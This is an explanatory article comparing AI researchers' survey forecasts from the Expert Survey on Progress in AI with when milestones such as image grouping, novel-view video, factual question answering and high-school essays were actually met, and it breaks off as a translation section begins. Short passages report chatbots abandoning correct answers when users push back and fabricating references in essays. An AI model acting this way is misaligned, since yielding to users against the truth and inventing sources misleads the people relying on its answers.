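# How AI researchers' survey forecasts for specific milestones compare with what happened

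## The surveys and the forecasts they collected

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring survey in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various things, and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's headline forecast, for when machines will outperform people at every task, can't be checked yet. But respondents also gave dates for much narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. The first panel answered in the early summer of 2016, and ten years later most of its dates for these milestones had passed, so those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

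### The four rounds

For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. About a fifth (352) responded. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2022, and then a broader group.

| Survey | When it ran | Where the invited researchers had published | Respondents |
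|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS), ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 |

The jump in responses in 2023 came from surveying four more venues and offering payment. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two groups of about a thousand people and offered payment to only one group. It then offered everyone $50, and 15% of those it could reach replied, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that people from the new venues held much the same opinions as people from the old ones.

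AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580.

The forecasts come from people who publish at academic venues. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some overlap. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Self-selection among the people invited seems a smaller worry, at least for the milestones. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's topic. Researchers who did not respond had more citations on average than those who did (4,528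 against 2,741), but among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a person expected machines to outperform people at everything. Where they had gone to university mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia expected this decades earlier than those who had studied in North America.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey, which again asked machine-learning researchers about AI milestones and compared the number that had been reached with the number the forecasts implied.

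### Tasks, occupations and the meaning of "feasible"

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks. Some involve language, such as translating text, transcribing speech in a noisy room or answering questions with the help of the internet. There are also games (poker, StarCraft 2, Go, Angry Birds, old Atari titles) and physical jobs like assembling a LEGO set. Others are mathematical, visual, musical or literary, including writing a novel that makes the New York Times best-seller list. AI Impacts repeated all 32 in 2022 and 2023, whether or not it thought AI had already managed them. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team made several minor edits to the task descriptions over the years to keep them accurate.

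In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks:

- building a payment-processing website
- fine-tuning a large language model (training an existing model further for some purpose)
- finding and patching a security flaw
- replicating a machine-learning paper
- writing a machine-learning paper
- solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics
- installing the wiring in a house

Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so each task had between 24 and 52 respondents in 2016 and about 250 by 2023.

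A task's date depends heavily on what the organisers meant by "feasible". They counted a task as feasible once any of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, and for years before anyone sells it. A full demonstration shows that the task was feasible by that day at the latest, and probably some months before. The lack of a demonstration doesn't show that a task is too hard, because it may be that no well-funded lab wanted to spend a year on a task such as Angry Birds. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a system that needed very expensive computing to fold one shirt would still count, provided it folded as well and as fast as the wording requires.

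The survey asked about occupations separately and set a stricter standard for them. A smaller group of respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become fully automatable. The organisers again asked about feasibility, not adoption, but the machine had to do the job without help, and do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts for a task and for a similar-sounding job should therefore differ. In its notes on the first round, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) warns readers against comparing the task "math research" with the job "AI researcher" as if the two answers measured difficulty on one scale.

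### Two ways of asking the same thing

AI Impacts asked about every milestone in two forms and gave each respondent only one of them. The fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will take until the chance that the task is feasible reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years question starts from the other end and asks how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but the wording and the results that AI Impacts published both have 20.)

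A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions. In 2016, two random halves of the same panel each answered one of these questions about when AI would compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and deliver it as an audio file. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question expected a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20. The median respondent to the fixed-years question put the chance at only 27.5% within 10 years and 50% within 20.

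The larger 2023 sample shows the same gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared the answers on retail salespeople. When asked the fixed-years question, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. When asked the fixed-probabilities question, about 85% of respondents gave a 50% chance by that year or earlier. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. Grace and colleagues note that earlier forecasting research found similar gaps but gave no clear guidance on which form produces more accurate predictions.

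The gap is only a general tendency, though, and some tasks don't follow it. In 2016 the median time to an even chance was exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 tasks. If the two forms of the question agreed, the median probability within 10 years would be 50% for all 15. It was 50% for five, lower for seven, including the pop song, and higher for three (transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer). The number of medians at exactly 10 years suggests that people meant "about a decade", so a difference of a year or so from such a forecast should not count for much.

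### From individual answers to an aggregate date

For each milestone, the organisers combined all the answers to both questions into one curve, and the publicised date comes from that curve.

Whichever version of the question respondents answer, each supplies three pairs of a number of years and a probability, so the answers can be treated the same way. The median answers on the high-school essay give (2 years, 10%), (7 years, 50%) and (15 years, 90%), and the median answers to the fixed-years version give (10 years, 25%), (20 years, 50%) and (50 years, 90%).

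The organisers then draw a smooth curve F(t) through each person's three points, where F(t) is the probability that the task is feasible within t years. They use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, which starts from zero at the date of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its exact form, one for shape and one for scale. The organisers pick the pair that minimises the squared misses, which for the first respondent above means making this sum as small as possible:

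[F(2) − 0.10]² + [F(7) − 0.50]² + [F(15) − 0.90]²

Lastly they average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The aggregate date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%.

Adamczewski has criticised the curve-fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it cannot in general match three points, and a bad fit tends to ignore the 10% or the 90% answer altogether. One respondent had said 90% by year 150, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma with curves that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed. Taking the median of the curves in each year, instead of the mean, gave noticeably different and more confident forecasts, and Adamczewski was unsure which method is better.

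Averaging forecasters' probability curves can give a later date than taking the median of their individual dates. Suppose three people reach even odds for a milestone at 5, 7 and 30 years, and that in year 7 they put its probability at 70%, 50% and 5%. The median date is 7 years. But the sceptic's 5% lowers the average probability in year 7 to about 42%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later.

### One survey, two dates

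The 2016 survey therefore has two sets of dates in circulation. On the fixed-probabilities question, the middle respondent's time to a 50% chance was 7 years, both for translating as well as a fluent amateur and for writing a high-school essay, which gives 2023 for both. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives 2024 for translation and 2026 for essays. Most of the difference comes from combining the two forms of the question. The paper's supplement reports finding no reason to prefer either form, so "we simply average over the two framings". Averaging whole curves also affects the dates. The paper's long table of milestones labels its column of years "median", and AI Impacts had to explain that this refers to the 50% point of the combined curve, not to the middle respondent.

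The figures below, from AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues, show how far apart the measures can be.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Median answer (years to a 50% chance) | Median probability within 10 years | Aggregate (years to a 50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50% | 8 |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
| US Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 |
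| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | 65% | 7.8 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | 8.4 |

The choice between the median answer and the aggregate date hardly matters for translation, but it does for Go. The median answer for Go was around the end of 2024 and the aggregate date is 2034, so a lab that reached the milestone in 2027 would be late by the first measure and well ahead by the second. The aggregate date is not always the later one, as the speech and LEGO rows show.

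The choice also changes how many tasks the researchers seem to have expected AI to achieve within ten years. The median answers put 28 of the 32 tasks within that period. On the fixed-years question, only 16 tasks had a median probability of at least 50% for the same period. The combined curves give 20, the count that Grace and colleagues published.

The verdicts below use the median answer, and also give the aggregate date wherever it would change the verdict. The median answer is a number that a respondent gave, with no curve fitted to it. Others have graded it too. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk magazine article that reviewed the 2016 list, uses the median answer and so gives 2023 as the forecast for translation. But the median answer leaves out the half of the panel that answered the fixed-years question, who were generally more cautious, and in 2016 it rests on roughly twenty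 people per task. The fixed-years answers are used later to score the probabilities. The aggregate date is the better guide to changes between surveys, because the results that Grace and colleagues display for 2022 and 2023 all combine the two forms of question.

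## Deciding when a milestone has been met: three image tasks

Levermore (2023), writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the Asterisk article, each graded all 32 tasks of the 2016 survey in 2023. Both warned that their gradings were subjective. Levermore's list and Alexander's first table agree on every task except the high-school essay. The two are not independent, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post, according to the acknowledgements in a forum copy, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. Alexander also contradicts himself on one image task, which he dates to 2021 in his first table and marks as unmet in the next two.

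### The grading steps

Each verdict below comes from the same steps.

1. Read the full wording of the task, because short labels drop conditions. For one image task the survey asks for a system that can "group" unfamiliar objects, while the short name that Grace and colleagues list beside it has "classify", which is a different skill.
2. Find the first public demonstration that meets the wording, and take the date on which it became public.
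3. Ask whether a well-funded lab could have done it earlier.
4. Give a strict reading, which requires every condition in the wording, and a generous one, which accepts a close substitute.
5. Count the median answer forward from the start of June 2016, the middle of the survey period. Alexander adds the years to 2016 itself, which puts a forecast of 4.5 years at 2020.5 instead of the end of 2020.
6. Give one of five verdicts. A milestone is *early* if AI met it more than a year before the median answer, *on time* if within a year of it, and *late* if more than a year after. An unmet milestone is *overdue* if that date has passed and *not yet due* if it hasn't.

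### How a date can go wrong

The hardest step is judging whether a lab could have done the task earlier, because the survey asked when tasks would become feasible and graders can only see when somebody did them. Levermore allowed for a year's delay, comparing what AI had publicly done by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey, with what the panel had expected to be feasible after 5.5 years. The one-year delay is only a guess, so the verdicts here use the date of the demonstration and note where assuming the task was feasible a year earlier would change the result.

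Labs also keep some results private. Levermore counted only public achievements and thought his total was probably too low for that reason. Portfolio reports that the leading companies have retreated from academic venues, which has probably made the problem worse since Levermore's count. A product launch shows that a system exists, but it often comes without the measurements a grader needs.

Sometimes nobody runs the test. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes what happened to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in which programs had to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Forecasters on the site predicted the results of two contests in a row, and the organisers cancelled both. The essay instead uses a similar test within GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks, where scores had risen a lot. Graders of the survey often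 have to use a substitute like this.

The absence of reports that AI has done a task is stronger evidence that it can't when the task is easy to try. In early 2023, Levermore did not count the school essay milestone as met. When a reader objected, he replied that someone would have publicised a ChatGPT essay that had earned high marks. This is a fair argument because any pupil with an internet connection can try it, but it would be a poor one for a task that needs a robot and a year of engineering.

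A loose grader, by contrast, may count a milestone as met because of a demonstration that works on the examples its makers picked but fails on others. This mistake is especially likely with image systems because a good picture is so persuasive.

The three image tasks raise most of these problems. The table gives the 2016 panel's median answers to the fixed-probabilities question (published by AI Impacts), the dates those answers imply, and the two gradings from 2023.

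| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Levermore | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects | 2 years (mid-2018) | 4.5 years (end of 2020) | 6.5 years (end of 2022) | met | met in 2021 |
| Recognise an object after one labelled image | 4.5 years (end of 2020) | 8 years (mid-2024) | 20 years (mid-2036) | unmet | unmet |
| Make a video of a filmed scene from a new angle | 5 years (mid-2021) | 10 years (mid-2026) | 20 years (mid-2036) | met | met in 2021 in one table, unmet in two |

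### Grouping images of unseen objects

The survey's milestone is a system that can "correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes" after training on labelled images of completely different classes. The classes should resemble those of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. For example, a system trained on labelled pictures of cars, cats and chairs would have to sort unlabelled pictures of teapots, otters and violins by type of object.

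Researchers call this task novel class discovery, and one of their tests closely matches the milestone's wording. They train a network on 882 of ImageNet's classes, then have it sort unlabelled photographs from 30 of the remaining 118. In 2019, a method from Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford put about 78% of the images in the right group. By the summer of 2021, two other teams had reached about 90%.

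The milestone's wording sets no pass mark and makes no comparison with people, so whether 90% is enough is a judgement. The test was easier than real life in one way, because the researchers told the systems how many groups to make. Still, 90% across thirty unfamiliar classes is a reasonable meaning of "correctly". On the strict reading, the milestone was met in the summer of 2021, which is on time against a median forecast of late 2020. A grader who accepted 78% would date it to 2019 and call it early.

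On a generous reading, CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, met the milestone. It learned to judge how well a piece of text fits an image from 400 million pictures and their captions, collected from the internet. Given the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and no labelled examples, it chose the right name for 76% of the photographs, matching a standard network trained on more than a million labelled ones. But CLIP had surely been trained on captioned pictures of objects like teapots and otters, so they were hardly new to it, and it has to be given the list of names. It is much more useful than the systems built for novel class discovery, but it fails the strict reading because it learned from captioned pictures.

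Under both readings, the milestone was met on time, and a head start of a year would not change that. But the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave a 50% chance within ten years, or by mid-2026, and by that forecast AI was about five years early.

### Recognising an object after one picture

For this task, a system sees one labelled image of a new object and must then recognise the object in real scenes "to the extent that a typical human can". In the survey's example, a system that has seen one picture of a platypus should be able to spot platypuses in nature photographs. The system is allowed to train on labelled images of other objects.

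The obvious candidates in 2016 were few-shot classifiers, networks that learn a new category from a handful of examples. Their usual test is narrower than the milestone. The system is given one picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and must match a further picture to one of them. Prototypical networks, a well-known method from 2017, got about half of these right on small ImageNet photographs, where guessing would get a fifth. It is much harder to recognise a platypus in a muddy river without a list of five options.

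CLIP did not meet the wording either, and in 2021 people still learned far more than it did from a single picture. In OpenAI's report on CLIP, volunteers who sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds got 54% right with no examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. Across a range of image tests, CLIP did worse when the researchers trained a classifier on one example per category than when they gave it the category names. It needed about four examples per category to do as well as it had with the names.

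In September 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users upload photographs. A user could then show GPT-4 an unfamiliar object and ask whether it appeared in another photograph. If a generous grader accepted this, the task would have been met about nine months before the median answer of mid-2024. That would count as on time, because a task has to be met a year ahead to count as early. Measured against the aggregate forecast of 9.4 years, or late 2025, it would be early.

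The strict reading is harder to satisfy. A model trained on much of the internet has already seen many platypuses, so a fair test needs objects that are new to the model, perhaps newly invented ones. Ordinary people also need to take the same test. Doveh and colleagues came fairly close to such a test in late 2024. They showed vision-language models a particular object in a few pictures and asked them to find it in another, and even GPT-4o did badly. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, finds every instance of a given thing in an image, and Meta put it at 75–80% of human performance. But that test mostly specified the things by written name, so it doesn't measure learning from one photograph.

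No published comparison with people seems to cover the milestone's whole wording, so on a strict reading the milestone is overdue. That verdict may well be unfair to the panel. Doveh's team improved its models considerably by training them further on video frames that repeatedly showed the same object, which suggests that a lab with far more money could have gone further if it had tried. The task probably became feasible on time or a little late, but the evidence isn't good enough to say when.

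### A new view of a filmed scene

For the video task, a system must watch a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video of the same scene "from a substantially different angle". The survey's example is a video of a walk through a house, made from footage that follows a very different path through it.

In March 2020, researchers at Berkeley, Google and San Diego introduced neural radiance fields, or NeRFs, which were a big step forward. A NeRF is a small neural network that stores one scene. It gives a colour and a density (how much light is blocked) for any point in space and any viewing direction. To draw one pixel of a new view, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene, uses the network to get the colour and density at points along it, and adds up the colours, giving less weight to whatever lies behind something solid. To train the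 network, researchers use it to redraw existing photographs of the scene and adjust it until the drawings match. The photographs can be video frames, once other software has worked out where the camera was for each.

In the summer of 2023 a French and German group replaced the network with millions of soft coloured blobs. This method, called Gaussian splatting, gave similar quality and could draw new views in real time.

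The results looked superb, but the usual test was easy. Researchers commonly held back every eighth photograph and had the system redraw it, so each test view was close to views the system had trained on. Warburg, Weber and colleagues criticized this test in 2023 when they released Nerfbusters. They filmed each scene twice along different paths, trained on one video and tested on the other, which is nearly what the survey describes. Away from the original path, NeRFs made from casual videos showed floating blotches and warped surfaces. A grader relying on the demonstration videos of 2020 would have missed these flaws.

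Later systems repaired much of the damage by adding a generative model that has learned what real scenes look like. Nvidia's Difix3D+, from March 2025, renders views away from the original camera path, cleans them up with an image generator, and feeds them back into the 3D model. Its makers tested it on the Nerfbusters scenes, among others, and reported large gains in realism. World Labs' Marble, from November 2025, turns text, pictures or video into a 3D scene that a user can explore. Any such system has to guess at the parts of a house that the camera never saw, but the milestone requires a realistic video and doesn't rule out plausible guesses.

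Other recent video generators fit less well. Kuaishou's ReCamMaster, also from March 2025, reshoots an existing video along a new camera path, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates places that a user can move around in. The strict reading requires an explicit 3D model, and neither system builds one.

On the generous reading, AI met the task in 2020, about six years before the median answer. The best candidate for the strict reading is Difix3D+, from March 2025, which is still early by about fifteen months. Someone who required a full walk through a house from one casual video might wait for Marble and count the task as met on time. The median answer was a round ten years, so a few months' difference doesn't mean much. The aggregate date was later, at 11.6 years (the start of 2028), and all of these systems came out more than two years before it.

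Alexander's two entries for this task correspond roughly to the two readings. In 2023 a generous grader could say that AI had met it, and a strict one could say that it hadn't. But he uses both in one article, and his totals depend on which he uses. He counts six milestones that came sooner than the 2016 panel expected, and the video task is one of them. When he turns to the 2022 panel he counts nine milestones that AI had met, and the video task is no longer there. (Neither is speech transcription, which he had dated to 2022.)

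Levermore marked the video task as met, but his table labels it "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task. A video made from one photograph only needs to look plausible. The survey task was to produce a second view of a filmed place, which can be checked against footage from a second camera.

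## Answering questions and writing school essays

Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and read the reply, so evidence on these four language tasks is much easier to find than evidence on the image tasks. AI Impacts asked the 2016 panel when AI would be able to:

- answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert on the topic who has internet access, such as what makes oleander poisonous
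- do the same with open-ended factual questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on
- give good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as whether the thylacine (the Tasmanian tiger) is extinct
- write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors

For the factoid and open-ended questions, the system must also have found its answers on the internet.

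| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the 2016 median answer | Median answer in 2022 | Levermore, February 2023 | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions | 3, 5, 10 | mid-2021 | 2026.5 | met | met in 2022 |
| Open-ended questions | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | 2027 | met | met in 2022 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | mid-2026 | 2032 | met | met in 2022 |
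| High-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | mid-2023 | 2025 | unmet | met in 2023 |

The 2022 panel expected all four milestones later than the 2016 panel had. It finished answering on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The 2022 figures come from Asterisk, where Alexander again counts from the survey year, so 2026.5 means about the start of 2027.

### What changed between 2016 and 2022

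When the first panel answered, most question-answering research was about reading comprehension. In June 2016 a Stanford group released SQuAD, a set of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, in which a program had to mark the words that answered each question. Programs soon did this well. In 2017 researchers from Stanford and Facebook found that a program's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 30% when it had to search all of Wikipedia instead of being given the right paragraph.

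Pretrained language models were the biggest change. Researchers train such a model to predict the next word (or, more exactly, word fragment) in a huge amount of text, adjusting it whenever it predicts badly. Predicting well requires knowing a lot about grammar, style and facts, so the model learns these without anyone labelling the text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 71% of the questions in a standard trivia test from memory, after seeing some examples. It could also write fluent paragraphs on almost any topic.

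A pretrained model only continues a text. If a user asked GPT-3 a question, it might reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Instruction tuning fixes this. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained the first to produce answers that the second scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

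Pretraining and instruction tuning don't let a model look anything up. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI presented in December 2021, typed queries into a search engine, opened pages, copied out useful passages and wrote an answer that cited them. Researchers had therefore published all of these methods before the 2022 panel gave its dates. ChatGPT had both kinds of training but couldn't search the web at launch. Microsoft put a search-connected OpenAI model into Bing in February 2023.

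### Factoid questions

An expert with a browser hardly ever gets an easy factoid question wrong, so a machine has very little room to do better. Levermore and Alexander both counted this milestone as met after ChatGPT came out, but the wording requires finding answers online, and ChatGPT answered from memory. Memory was unreliable even in much later models. In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, and GPT-4o got only 38% of them right without searching. That score somewhat exaggerates how unreliable its memory was, because the question writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

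Scores are much higher with search. OpenAI reported 90% for a search version of GPT-4o in March 2025, and Perplexity, a search company, reported about 94% for its research tool. A person OpenAI asked to answer 1,000 of the questions matched the official answers 94% of the time. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions are flawed, so the test could hardly show that a system was better than a careful person with a browser.

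The products most people use do a little worse. In early 2026 the *New York Times* and Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results on the SimpleQA questions. They found about 91% of the answers accurate, up from 85% the previous autumn.

AI assistants have done much worse in audits of their answers about the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions and graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

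The journalists did not grade human answers to the same questions, and news changes faster than facts about oleander, so the 45% doesn't show that an expert would have done better. But some errors were on very easy questions. Some assistants answered that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April 2025, before the journalists collected the answers in May and June.

On a generous reading, AI met the factoid milestone in February 2023, when Bing could search and write an answer. That is about 20 months late, though it would count as on time if a lab could have done it a year earlier. February 2023 is also on time against the aggregate date of August 2023 (7.2 years). On a strict reading, the milestone is overdue, because the best systems have roughly matched a person with a browser and nobody has shown that they beat an expert.

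### Open-ended questions and questions with no settled answer

An AI has more room to beat an expert on open-ended questions, because one correct answer can be clearer or fuller than another. OpenAI tested WebGPT on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred its answers to those written by contractors, who used the same browsing tool but weren't experts on each topic.

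Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from Reddit that a physician had already answered and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of comparisons. The physicians were volunteers whose answers averaged about 50 words, a quarter of the length of ChatGPT's, so part of the preference was probably for longer answers. ChatGPT also didn't look anything up on the internet.

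OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues released in November 2024, comes closer to the survey's wording. It searches 45 million scientific papers before it answers. Scientists wrote answers to research questions in their fields, and other experts compared these with the system's answers. When OpenScholar ran on GPT-4o, the experts preferred its answers 70% of the time. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the searching.

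On a generous reading, WebGPT met the open-ended milestone in December 2021, four and a half years before the median forecast. On a strict reading, the best date is November 2024, with OpenScholar, which is still about 19 months early. A very strict grader could object that OpenScholar covers only science and that no one has run such a test on home insurance or household wiring. But research questions are generally harder than those, so this would be an odd reason to call the milestone overdue.

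The task of answering questions with no settled answer has an easier standard, because it requires only "good answers," with no mention of an expert or the internet. A good answer on the thylacine would say that the last known animal died in a Hobart zoo in 1936 and that people have reported sightings ever since, but none has been confirmed. ChatGPT could write such an answer when it was released in November 2022, so the milestone was met on both readings about three and a half years earlier than forecast.

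The best argument against that verdict is that chatbots tend to give in to the user. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic showed that several leading assistants often gave up a correct answer when a user doubted it, and on a disputed question a user can easily push a chatbot to either side. This is a defect, but the survey question concerns the answer a system gives, not how well it defends that answer.

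### Do the essays earn high marks?

When Levermore graded the essay milestone in February 2023, he had only conflicting anecdotes as evidence. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he cited a high-school teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower, and a university social policy essay, pieced together from ChatGPT's paragraphs, that got 53. A reader countered with the case of Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor in Michigan, who had found that ChatGPT wrote "the best paper in the class". Levermore thought the student had probably written some of it.

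One reader then tested the survey's own example by asking ChatGPT for a 1,200-word essay on how whaling affected the industrial revolution. A friend of hers who teaches history gave the essay 5 out of 9, maybe a 6, on the scale for British pupils aged 14 to 16. The teacher liked the structure but wanted deeper analysis and more detail about particular people and companies. The reader concluded that the grade was not quite a high mark.

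Stronger evidence was already public. In December 2022 Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University used one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to write ten submissions for a physics module that requires five short essays, several of them on the history of science. Five markers gave the submissions an average of 71%, which equalled the average for real students on the module and is a first, the top class of British degree. Each essay was only 300 words, but the module was well above high school level.

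OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published the model's results on American school exams. On the Advanced Placement US history exam, which high-school students take for college credit and which includes essays, GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 scored 4. The scores also cover multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI hired the contractors who marked the essays, so the results are weaker evidence than a blind comparison with students.

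In 2023, Herbold and colleagues compared essays on 90 topics from an online forum where high-school students post their work for feedback. Each topic had one essay each from a student, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and GPT-4. At a training event, 111 teachers rated the essays on seven-point scales for qualities such as logic, completeness and vocabulary, without being told who had written which. On average, GPT-3.5's essays scored about 0.7 points higher than the students', and GPT-4's about one point higher. However, most of the students were writing in a second language, and the topics were general ones, such as whether children should learn to compete or cooperate, rather than history.

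Later tests at universities gave more mixed results:

- **Reading.** Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams under 33 invented student names. Markers missed 94% of them and gave them about half a grade more than real students. The advantage disappeared in the final-year module.
- **Oxford.** Revell and colleagues compared AI essays on Old English poetry with those of first-year students. The AI essays averaged 60 and the students' 64, a gap small enough to be chance. The markers complained that the AI essays described the poems more than they analysed them, and they guessed correctly who had written an essay 79% of the time.

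Chatbots also invented sources. In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked the references in short papers written by ChatGPT and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. A history teacher who checks footnotes would mark down an essay with fabricated references. Still, most of the studies suggest that AI essays did well at school level and lost their advantage as the work became more specialised. It seems safe to conclude that GPT-4's essays would get high marks in a high-school class, and the best GPT-3.5 essays probably would too.

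### Plagiarism detectors and AI detectors

Plagiarism software measures how much of an essay matches web pages, published work and earlier submissions. A language model writes word by word and seldom copies long passages, so the requirement to pass a plagiarism check has been easy to meet. The Durham team's essays showed 2% matching text in one checker and 7% in another. Khalil and Er ran 50 ChatGPT essays through similar software in early 2023 and judged 40 of them highly original.

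AI-text detectors look for statistical signs that a machine wrote the text, such as unusually predictable wording, rather than for a matching source. Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. Liang and colleagues tried seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged more than half as machine-written. Detectors have improved a lot since. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes.

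The milestone's wording mentions only plagiarism detectors, not AI detectors, and it was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues' short label for the task also includes the phrase "without plagiarizing", which suggests that they had copying in mind. So an essay could meet this condition even if a teacher could tell that a machine wrote it. If AI detectors counted, an essay that passed in 2023 might fail today, and the milestone would become harder to meet each year.

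### Was the essay forecast exactly right?

Levermore and Alexander disagree mainly about the cut-off date. Levermore counted what was public in February 2023. He later said that GPT-4 probably met the criteria, but he did not change his verdict because GPT-4 came out a few weeks after his cut-off. Alexander wrote later in the year and dated the essay milestone to 2023, although his opening paragraphs say that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", which would be 2022.

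On a generous reading, AI met the milestone in December 2022 with the Durham essays, and on a strict reading, it did so in March 2023 with GPT-4. Both dates fit the median forecast of mid-2023, which Alexander calls "exactly right".

Whether the praise is deserved depends on which forecast he grades. Grace and colleagues published a date of 2026 for essays, and GPT-4 arrived nearly three years before that. The half of the panel that answered the fixed-years question was further off, since its median respondent gave a 50% chance only by 2036. Only the fixed-probabilities half was right, and its median respondent's range ran from a 10% chance by 2018 to a 90% chance by 2031. An outcome near the middle of such a wide range is a good result for the forecast, but it is partly luck.

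Using 2023 as the date may make the panel's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the survey asked when the essay would be feasible. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If a lab could have produced the essays a year before GPT-4's release, they were feasible by March 2022, which is earlier than even the median answer.

The 2022 panel's forecast of 2025 also looks too late, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the month the survey closed. When the next panel was surveyed in October 2023, ChatGPT had been available for almost a year. That panel expected the essay to be the second of the 39 tasks that AI would achieve, but it gave later dates than the 2022 panel for answering open-ended questions and questions with no settled answer.

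## Translation, speech and telephone banking

The remaining language milestones involve a second language, a voice or a customer on the telephone, so they are harder to check than a chatbot's essay. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to:

- translate most kinds of writing, in "most popular languages", at the level of someone who speaks both languages fluently but has no skill as a translator
- translate speech in a new language, given only films subtitled in that language
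- translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of experts, using a single document that exists in both languages
- transcribe speech in a variety of accents and in a noisy place as well as a typical person
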